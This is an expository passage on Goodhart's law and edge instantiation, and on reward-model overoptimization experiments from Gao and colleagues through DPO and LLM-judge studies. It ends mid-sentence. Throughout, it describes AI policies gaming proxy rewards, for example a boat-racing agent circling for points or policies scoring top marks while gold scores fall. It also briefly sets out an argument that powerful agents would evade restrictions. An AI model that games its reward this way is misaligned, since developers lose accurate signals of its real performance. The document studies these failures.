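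Climbing isn't always riskier than random search. Another answer compared local search to water flowing downhill across the United States. Death Valley lies below sea level, but water starting at a random place is much more likely to end up at the mouth of the Mississippi, because so much of the country drains there. If good designs are surrounded by many nearly good ones, and deceptive designs are isolated, a climber may find the good ones more often than a random search would. In the circle example, the climber goes straight to the extreme because nothing on the way can stop it.

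In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, Manheim argues that a long search alone is no sign of an extremal result, because the search method may just be inefficient. He would look instead for proxy values far above those in most of the space, or for unusually large or small inputs. By that standard, reaching 4.9 through 45 trillion random draws is as worrying as reaching it in a few steps to the right.

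### Do the four types hold up?

The most direct criticism, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, is that regressional Goodhart isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. If seven-footers are on average better at basketball than six-footers, height is an imperfect measure of ability, but selecting on it doesn't make it a worse one. The critic also found the adversarial category too broad. It depends on agents and their aims, while the regressional and extremal categories are statistical, so it is hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case.

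Manheim replied that the paper had already described adversarial Goodhart as less clear than the other types, and that he had since tried to sort out the cases involving several agents. In his view, conflicting goals or poor coordination cause these failures, but each could also happen to a single agent. That supports the critic's point about overlap, because the adversarial label then describes who caused a failure, while the other labels describe how the proxy failed. The critic seems to be right about the wording of the law for the regressional type. But a taxonomy of what goes wrong under selection still needs a name for the ordinary shortfall, if only so that it can be subtracted before looking for worse failures.

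When a reader asked whether extremal Goodhart was a special case of regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant said it wasn't, but that the two can't be completely separated because regressional error is always present. In the circle example, a boundary turns a shortfall into a decline.

The line between extremal and causal failures is harder to draw. In Manheim's example, a person fills a cup by trying to get the water level near the top. Pouring until the water spills over is an extremal failure, while moving the cup next to a wall to catch more water, and breaking it, is a causal failure that requires no extreme value. According to the test in Garrabrant's post, causal Goodhart disappears if one picks among samples with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise it. By this test, the direct maximizer in the circle shows both failures. As it moves right, it doesn't gain the true value that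 sampling would have brought, which is a causal failure, and its endpoint at (5, 0) is an extremal failure.

Even the taxonomy's originator has trouble classifying some cases. *Embedded Agency* suggests that wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, might be extremal, causal, a fifth type or something else.

Later papers also use the names differently. Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. For example, if informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. They expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. By Garrabrant's test, however, it could not count as causal under best-of-n, which only picks among samples. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the types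 to coding agents, defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure. Its example is code that becomes fast but unmaintainable when an agent pushes hard for speed, which fits Garrabrant's extremal type more naturally.

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* instead classifies the failures by the decision-maker's mistake, which may be about what causes what, the shape of a relationship, or how the random part varies. In the sugar example, overlooking the bend in the curve would be a mistake about shape. El-Mhamdi and Hoang sort the failures by outcome, separating a weak form, in which more optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

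These schemes answer different questions, so a single failure can have a label in each. This overlap limits what a label can establish. If two researchers agree that a chatbot's answers got worse, but one calls the cause extremal and the other calls it causal, they may not disagree about the chatbot. They need to check whether the average true value starts to fall as the proxy rises, and whether it still does when they only select among samples.

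## Is edge instantiation the same thing as extremal Goodhart?

Edge instantiation and extremal Goodhart are not the same thing, because several standard examples fit only one of them. Molecular smiley faces fit both: they are a strange extreme that nobody intended, and they lie far outside the ordinary cases in which smiles went with happiness.

### Extreme scores and extreme solutions

Extremal Goodhart requires the proxy's value to be far from its usual range, whereas edge instantiation is about extreme features of the solution, such as the tiny size of each smile. Both occur in the smile example, because the number of smiles can reach 10^26 only if the faces shrink.

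Edge instantiation can occur without extremal Goodhart when the goal has a ceiling. With the 0-or-1 cauldron goal, the flooding plan replaces four buckets with an army of helpers but raises the expected score only from 0.999 to 0.9999. The tenfold drop in the risk of failure could be called extreme, but if ranking highest is enough to make a score extreme, every maximizer reaches an extreme value by definition, and the word no longer indicates how far the agent is from ordinary cases.

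*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, the post that Garrabrant later replaced with his taxonomy, gives an example of the opposite case. The example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. The proxy is the number itself, and the true value is the remainder after dividing it by 1,000. The two are equal up to 999, but at 1,000 the true value drops to 0. Their correlation is 0.994, yet a maximizer still picks 1,000, which is worthless. This option isn't bizarre, since 1,000 is just the number after 999. In a more familiar case, a diet with too much sugar is unhealthy, but it isn't a weird way to eat sweet things.

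Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, come closest to merging the two ideas. They class most failures of a badly designed objective as extremal Goodhart. For example, the designers of a boat-racing game expected an agent to follow the track, but it scored more by going in circles and hitting the same reward blocks repeatedly. The behavior was strange and the score was unusually high, so the case fits both edge instantiation and extremal Goodhart.

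Krakovna and Kumar's other kind is the side effect. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on reaching a door, and there is a vase in the way. The robot gets the maximum reward whether it takes the intended route or one that breaks the vase. Krakovna and Kumar call this extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency, because the reward wrongly leaves out the vase. This stretches the term, since the proxy has the same value on both routes and the bad one involves no unusual score. It isn't much of an edge instantiation either, because a broken vase is an ordinary accident and nothing pushes the robot toward it unless the shorter route goes through the vase. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where to draw the line between regressional and extremal effects.

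### Was there a correlation to break?

*Goodhart Taxonomy* defines a proxy as something that people have observed to correlate with the goal. Somebody can write down a goal for an AI without having observed any such correlation. When Schmidhuber proposed his compression goal, for example, his evidence consisted entirely of imagined cases. Nobody had watched a population of AIs and found that the better compressors did more science and art.

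One could treat those imagined cases as a sample in which the goal correlated with value, but the sample would be very biased. Arbital suggests that people who look for ways to satisfy a goal automatically search for ways they would like, so the bad options never enter the sample. Schmidhuber's confidence came from cases chosen because they were good, whereas a scout who has measured a thousand basketball players has found a real correlation and extends it too far.

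The distinction affects what a test can show. If a proxy has a track record, people can check at what score it starts to fail. Optimizing a goal that was bad from the start may not improve outcomes even at first. Neth makes the same point about proxies in general, noting that optimizing one sometimes makes things worse immediately. Improvement followed by decline is therefore typical of extremal Goodhart, but edge instantiation doesn't require it.

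Some researchers use Goodhart's name for claims that don't require a proxy to have ever correlated with the true goal. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that almost any stated goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument they examine has four premises: people will specify goals imperfectly, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources, people depend on those surroundings, and a powerful enough agent will get around restrictions. This argument is much closer to Yudkowsky's hypothesis than to Garrabrant's definition.

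### Finding a tall man and building a small smile

Manheim and Garrabrant say that extremal effects need selection pressure but no intervention, meaning that choosing among things that already exist is enough. For example, a basketball scout with a list of everyone's height could have found Robert Wadlow by picking the tallest person on it. Nobody would have had to make him tall for that purpose.

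Edge instantiation also needs a process that ranks options, and a long enough list might include a bizarre one. In the typical examples, however, the agent has to build the solution. A smile-maximizing machine, for instance, might build a face from 1,000 carbon atoms. The scout can meet the ten tallest people on the list before signing anyone, but the machine's owner can't inspect its solution in advance because it doesn't exist yet.

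Wadlow also differs from the molecular smiley face in how he satisfies the proxy. He really was 2.72 meters tall, and the only problem was that height no longer predicted ability. In the smiley face example, the word "smile" describes both the goal and the proxy, so there are two ways to fail, and Yudkowsky's definition covers both. The machine might be correctly counting the tiny face as a smile by its own definition, even though people find it a very unnatural example. Or the face might not be a smile at all, and the classifier has made a mistake on an input unlike its training pictures.

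The mistaken classifier resembles the wind gauge that misreads storms, which is an example of extremal Goodhart caused by faulty measurement. In the case of the literal smile, the count is accurate, but people never wanted what it counts. More accurate classification would fix the first failure but not the second.

### Extremes that do no harm

An extremal Goodhart effect is a failure by definition, because it occurs only when the proxy stops tracking the goal at the extreme. A solution can lie at an edge, though, without anything having gone wrong.

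Neth gives a simple case in which two attributes, x and y, can add up to at most 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Maximizing the proxy drives x, the attribute it omits, to its minimum, as Russell describes, and as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do too. If that minimum is 0, the result is x = 0 and y = 5, and this extreme outcome also gives the highest possible true utility, 10.

Neth also states a condition, which he calls Actual Balance, under which the extreme must be bad. Some omitted attribute has to start above its minimum, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum has to be worse than the starting state. A university department that rewards the number of papers meets this condition if its papers now have some significance and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing it. Maximizing the count will then eventually leave the department worse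 off than it began. The condition is plausible for many things people care about, but it needs a separate argument in each case.

The harmless cases show that "edge" has two meanings in this debate. It can be a geometric claim that some variable is at its limit, or a judgment that a solution looks weird and unwanted. For Yudkowsky's hypothesis to hold, solutions must be edges in the second sense, but most of the mathematics shows only that some variable is at its limit.

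### How an edge can make the true reward fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall of true reward with a geometric model that has literal edges. They consider systems with a finite number of states and actions. For any policy, they calculate how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight, and use these frequencies as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a polygon or a cube, and the policies that never randomize are at its corners.

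A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. For any reward function, expected reward therefore increases at a constant rate in one fixed direction across the whole shape. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

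The simplest version to draw has one state and three actions. Suppose that a chatbot can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The policies then form an equilateral triangle with a corner for each answer. At the center, the chatbot gives each answer a third of the time. The proxy increases fastest in the direction parallel to the side from C to A. An optimizer that starts at the center and always moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest will shift probability from C to A and leave B's probability unchanged. When C's probability reaches zero, the path meets the side between A and B. It can't continue in that direction, so it turns and follows the side to corner A.

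| Position | Chance of A, B, C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 4 |
| Side AB | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Corner A | 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 |

The true reward improves while A replaces C and falls while A replaces B, ending below its starting value. Both reward functions stay the same throughout, but the direction in which the optimizer can still move changes.

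Karwowski and colleagues show that a turn can make the true reward fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the face that the path has hit. In the triangle these angles are 71 and 30 degrees, and the true reward falls. If B were worth only 2, the two rewards would be 11 degrees apart, and the true reward would increase the whole way, from 1.7 to 2.7 to 3.

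The two legs of the path are equally long, but the proxy gains 2 on the first and only 1 on the second. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy never gains faster after a turn than before it. As the path goes on, the angle between it and the proxy's direction grows, which leaves more room for the true reward to decline. They conclude that the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

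Practical algorithms turn more gradually. One of the two methods that Karwowski and colleagues used adds a bonus for randomness, which keeps the policy from settling on one action, and reduces it step by step. With this method on the triangle, the true reward peaks at about 4.3, when the chatbot still gives answer C 16% of the time, and then declines toward 3.

### How often it happened

To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments. These included grids that an agent had to cross, some with a cliff to avoid, as well as branching trees and networks of up to 512 states with random transitions. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random and set a random share of their values to zero. They used one as the true reward and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward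 than the last. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength and recorded the true reward.

The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Most of the drops were small, but they tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward. The peak tended to come later with closer proxies. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future had somewhat larger drops. The number of states made no significant difference.

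The 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail, because nobody designs a proxy by mixing in a random reward function. It does show that a fall can happen without unusual circumstances. It counts any drop from the peak, including cases where the final policy was still far better than the first.

The geometry also suggests when to stop optimizing. If the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they can stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its initial rate in the open interior. With θ set to 71 degrees, that threshold is about 0.95 times the initial rate. The rate on the triangle's second leg is half the initial rate, so the optimizer stops at the side, where the true reward is 5.

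This rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The rule protects against the worst true reward that fits the designers' knowledge, and the actual one is usually more favorable. If B were worth 2 and the designers still allowed for 71 degrees, they would stop at 2.7 when they could have reached 3.

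### What the geometry implies

A boundary alone can make the true reward fall, even when the relationship between the two rewards is the same across policies. In the triangle, the same two formulas hold everywhere, unlike in Manheim and Garrabrant's change of regime, and no small neglected term grows. The boundary changes which moves remain possible, as in Garrabrant's example of correlated points inside a circle.

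The triangle also counts as extremal by Garrabrant's test, since the failure remains when someone only selects among policies. For policies drawn evenly from the triangle, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.33. The average true reward rises to 5.25 at a proxy reward of 3, then declines steadily to 3 at a proxy reward of 6.

The rewards are linear in the probabilities of the answers, whatever values they assign to individual answers. But the relationship between the proxy and true rewards of individual answers bends at the top. Answers with proxy rewards of 0, 3 and 6 have true rewards of 0, 9 and 3, because the proxy ranks the two better answers in the wrong order. The geometry explains when this error begins to outweigh the gains, but not why the proxy makes it.

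It also gives only weak support to edge instantiation. The proxy's best policy is at a corner, but so is the best policy by the true reward, which is to give answer B every time, so being at a corner can't be what makes a policy bad. The model also has no information about whether answer A would seem strange to anyone, because A is only a label with two numbers attached.

Kovarik and colleagues raise this problem for formal models in general. They say that to assess the argument for extinction, a model has to build actions like "help" and "harm" out of smaller parts rather than treat them as basic, let the agent take apart nearly anything, and leave room for events the designer didn't foresee. The triangle is easy to solve because it has none of these features, and a model with all of them may be too complicated for anyone to solve.

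### Acid, lasers and the names people use

A thought experiment about surgery has all the features of both ideas. An AI learns from records of surgeons cutting out tumors, each scored by how few cancer cells remained. It is then put in charge of treating patients, with far more power than a surgeon has. It could use a scalpel, remove the tumor more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid, which leaves no cancer cells. The score tracked health in the records, but a strong optimizer pushes it to a value where it no longer does, using a grotesque method that literally satisfies the score.

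The laser, like the acid, is absent from the records and scores higher than any surgeon, but it is a real improvement. An AI therefore can't tell good solutions from terrible ones by how far they are from familiar cases. One proposal is for the AI to look at what else went with a high score, such as surviving the operation, and to preserve those patterns. This rules out acid. But successful patients also lived longer, and so paid more taxes and were more prone to dementia. An AI that preserved every pattern would have to preserve the higher rate of dementia too, unless people told it which patterns they cared about.

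Writers who discuss both ideas usually connect them without equating them. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* lists edge instantiation among several related concepts, alongside overfitting and regression to the mean. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes molecular smiley faces as an apparent case of a broader problem, which is that optimizing a proxy favors cases where the proxy overestimates the true value. It adds that maximizing happiness would produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only 10^−30 of the possible number, while maximizing smiles would produce no happiness.

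This broader problem also includes cases that belong to neither idea. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and the other five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that are typically off by $100. The agent will pick one of the bad actions about 90% of the time, because a large random error made it look best. The action needn't be strange, and no relationship that used to hold has failed. So edge instantiation and extremal Goodhart could both be forms of Goodhart's curse and still differ from each other.

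The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, treats extremal Goodhart as the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures. The argument is that the correlation between proxy and true value disappears over a large enough space of options, so the option with the highest proxy value is no better than a random one. He mentions edge instantiation as part of the same family of worries. He also says that the argument is not airtight, and the small models support that caveat. The end of the path is exactly average in the circle, below average in the triangle, and the best possible outcome in Neth's example with x + 2y.

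In edge instantiation, the trade-off lets us predict the direction of the change. Smiles shrink, for example, because small ones use less matter. If we knew only that the correlation vanishes, we would have no reason to expect small smiles in particular.

The simplest version of Goodhart's law is too broad to show that edge instantiation is the same thing as extremal Goodhart. In *All I know is Goodhart*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong says this version is just that maximizing a proxy differs from maximizing the real objective. Every harmful edge instantiation fits that description, but so does nearly every other failure of a stated goal.

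On the narrower definitions, the two ideas overlap when a proxy has a record of tracking the goal, a strong search pushes it far beyond that record, and the result is both bad and bizarre. The acid treatment is an example, and so are molecular smiley faces if the machine learned its goal from happy people. Only edge instantiation covers goals that never had a record, like Schmidhuber's, and goals whose score stays ordinary while the means become extreme, like the capped cauldron. Only extremal Goodhart covers failures that nobody would find strange, such as too much sugar, and failures that come from choosing among things that already exist. The true score can fall in either kind of failure, so telling whether edge instantiation has occurred requires looking at the solutions themselves.

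## What did the reward-model overoptimization experiments measure?

As Gao and colleagues optimized a policy against one reward model, they recorded the average score that a second reward model gave the policy's answers.

### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward model, which stood in for human raters, had 6 billion parameters. It came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The base policies were also GPT-3 models, which the researchers had first trained on human-written answers.

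A policy generated two answers to the same prompt, and the gold reward model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. Repeating this gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained the proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They left out two smaller models that did barely better than guessing.

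Because a reward model's scale has no natural zero, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged 0. It also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means that a policy's answers score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than the base policy's.

Most experiments optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, using best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Most PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the base policy.

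For best-of-n, one large batch of answers is enough to estimate the gold score at every smaller n. Suppose four answers, in order of rising proxy score, have gold scores of 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. There are six ways to draw two of them. The last answer has the higher proxy score in three of these pairs, the third in two and the second in one, so the expected gold score of best-of-2 is (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.4)/6, or 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.48 for a single draw, 0.68 for best-of-3 and 0.60 for best-of-4. The expected gold score rises and then falls because the answer with the highest proxy score does not have the highest gold score.

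The curve for a single prompt can be very uneven. Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, and the averages were smooth enough to fit with simple formulas.

### Two formulas and their peaks

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural choice because, for small changes to a policy, the gain in average score is proportional to it. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores higher. Changing the split to 55/45 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, and changing it to 60/40 gives 0.020 nats. The change to 60/40 adds twice as much to the average score but has four times the KL divergence.

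Gao and colleagues found that these two forms fitted the gold scores well:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The researchers estimated α and β from the data separately for each of the two methods. Roughly, α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down later.

Calculus gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the score is αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

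For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β − β log d. It is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is 4 nats, or about best-of-147. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, which is 7.4 nats.

The curves also differ in shape. The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d, so it is symmetric about its peak. In the example, its score is 0.75 at both d = 1 and d = 3. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly than it rose, and in the example its score is still 1.28 one unit of d past its peak.

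The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and tried several alternatives. One replaced log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but it extrapolated much worse. They had no theoretical reason for choosing the logarithm and kept it because it worked.

### A prediction for 60,000 samples

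The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is a prediction that the researchers made before they had the data. They chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000. The KL formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives the distances:

| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

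The formula predicted the new gold scores accurately. This is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to existing data, because anyone who tries enough formulas will find one that fits. The extrapolation was fairly short, though, since a sixtyfold increase in n increased d by only 30%.

The reinforcement-learning formula passed a weaker test, because the researchers had chosen its form after seeing complete runs. They fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the extended curve with the rest of the run.

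The KL values in the table are upper limits in practice, because the formula is exact only if no two answers tie, and a language model can produce the same text twice. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) therefore gives the formula as an upper bound on the KL divergence. If a base policy produced the answer the proxy scores highest half the time, no amount of sampling could raise the KL divergence above log 2 (0.69 nats). Ties like this are common for prompts with short answers and rare for essays.

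Surprisingly, the proxy scores were harder to model than the gold scores. They eventually seemed to grow in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted them poorly, and extrapolated fits underestimated them.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

The proxies' coefficients changed smoothly with size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, and only β declined as the proxies grew. They could then predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size.

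A small decrease in β can move the reinforcement-learning peak a long way, because β appears in an exponent. In the made-up example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79. A policy can therefore be optimized much further against a larger reward model before the gold score starts to fall, but under the fitted formula the score still falls eventually.

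More training data also helped, although the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later proposed a law for the effect of training data.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them brought little gain. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. The authors warned that this result contradicted others inside OpenAI and might be peculiar to their setup.

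The experiments also tested whether the small datasets had given the proxies too few training steps. A model that always predicts 50/50 has a loss of 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons took as many steps as the four passes and reduced the loss to 0.655. Repeating the data had no effect on the gold score after optimization, while the larger dataset improved it substantially.

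The researchers suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on test comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of whether that loss resulted from model size or the amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this. If it were true, developers could judge a reward model without optimizing anything against it, but later experiments have mostly contradicted it.

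### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimize. Lambert also describes PPO's KL divergence as much higher than best-of-n's. At a KL divergence of 10 nats from the initial policy, the gold score may therefore be well past its peak under best-of-n but still rising under PPO.

The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while the KL divergence of PPO without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

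Some of that movement may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose a policy chooses between two equally good phrases at ten places in an answer, each with a probability of one half. If it comes to use the same phrase every time at each place, it moves 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 moves, but the answers are no better or worse. Conversely, a well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot with very little KL divergence.

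Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but is a poor way to compare how much optimization different methods have applied. Best-of-n and PPO looked more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it then reached a higher peak gold score.

### What the gold score leaves out

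The gold reward model was a neural network trained on human comparisons. The proxies had the same architecture and were trained on its labels, so they may have shared some of its mistakes. An answer that exploited a shared mistake would raise both scores and count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues listed this correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not transfer to real human feedback.

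"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" lists as its main limitation that it did not measure the gap between the labels and what people want. Its example is a robotic hand that learned from human judgments to appear to grasp a ball. The people watching approved of the wrong behavior, so even a proxy that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded it.

The experiments also covered only one kind of task, answering InstructGPT prompts, although the researchers saw visually similar curves with WebGPT.

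*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) tested the early part of the curve using existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Several people had rated each item. One person's ratings served as the proxy, and the average of the others' ratings as the true quality. The researchers gave more weight to items that the proxy rated highly and calculated how much the average true quality rose.

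They predicted this gain with the expression A√KL + B·KL, which is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. For the summaries, they estimated A and B from 30% of the items and tested them on the rest. At 0.10 nats, the average gain was 0.215 on the raters' scale, and the prediction was off by 0.017 on average. Without the B term, the error was 0.031.

This supports using the square root with real people, but only for very gentle optimization, since the test stopped at 0.10 nats and even best-of-2 can reach 0.19. Choi and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the gain from a slight reweighting follows this expression for almost any proxy. A good fit at the start is therefore no evidence that quality will fall later. They say a negative B means only that the gains are beginning to level off.

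### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies an answer's base probability by e^(score/penalty). Solving that formula for the score gives the penalty times log(new probability/base probability), plus a constant for the prompt. The policy therefore also serves as a reward model. With a penalty of 0.1, a policy that doubles the probability of answer A and halves that of answer B implicitly scores A higher by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14.

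Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO give the policy no fixed outside score to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that the policy would overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. Instead of using a gold reward model, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

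GPT-4's preference for the policy's summaries again rose with KL divergence and then fell. Many runs were at their best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, is essentially their best-of-n formula, and it fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't establish whether the formula needs a logarithm. *RePO* (2025) fits the same type of curve to another direct method, replacing KL divergence with the gap in implicit score between preferred and rejected answers.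 This suggests that the curve is flexible more than it confirms a particular law.

A policy can go wrong even without an outside score. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A, and a third answer, C, never appears. If A and B start out equally likely, DPO's training loss is lowest when they stay equally likely, whatever the probability of C. Probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90% for A, B and C therefore fit the data as well as 50%, 50% and 0%. In a toy version of text generation, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences that were absent from the data. The accuracy with which a policy's implicit scores ranked the comparisons was also a poor predictor of the quality of its summaries.

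### Does the score have to rise and then fall?

So many studies have found this rise and fall in true reward that some researchers treat it as inevitable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the eventual decline a "structural guarantee" when developers optimize simplified objectives.

Optimizing an inaccurate proxy does not always make the result worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. Every number it produces is wrong, but it ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-n can only improve the result. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favor bad answers at the top of its ranking.

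*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the expected true score under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. The score can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Once it has risen and then started to fall, further sampling can't raise it again under these conditions. The hump in the measured curves is therefore an empirical finding about the reward models that people have trained, since the theorem also allows the other three shapes.

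### Judges that write their verdicts

By 2026, developers often used generative reward models, which are language models that write a verdict as text instead of returning a number from an added output layer. Some reason before giving the verdict.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with LLM judges. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores, then used them to train three different policies by reinforcement learning. Judges that didn't reason led to severe overoptimization at every size. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, as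 they had with larger reward models in 2022.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the gold judge's verdicts. They then used a version of DPO to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt and learned from the proxy's choice between them.

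The researchers rated the policies with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. In one run, both the policy and a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict had 4 billion parameters. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 after 320 steps and fell to 501 by step 460, while its proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972. By the gold ratings, stories from the step-320 policy would beat those from the step-460 policy about 85% of the time.

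Larger judges helped here too. Among judges that answered at once, each doubling of judge size went with a gain of about 136 Elo points, averaged over a run's five best stages, which corresponds to winning 69% of comparisons. The gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. These figures summarize a small set of runs and don't amount to a law like the one from 2022. Raychev and colleagues also tried fitting curves to KL divergence but did not use the fits as evidence, because earlier processing had altered their KL records in ways they couldn't fully reconstruct.

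Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to which judge to use. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher gold peaks in seven of eight settings. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 points, and in five settings the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Even among successive versions of a single reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The immediate judges' advantage may partly reflect the gold judge, which also answered without reasoning. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the immediate judge's policy in only 42.

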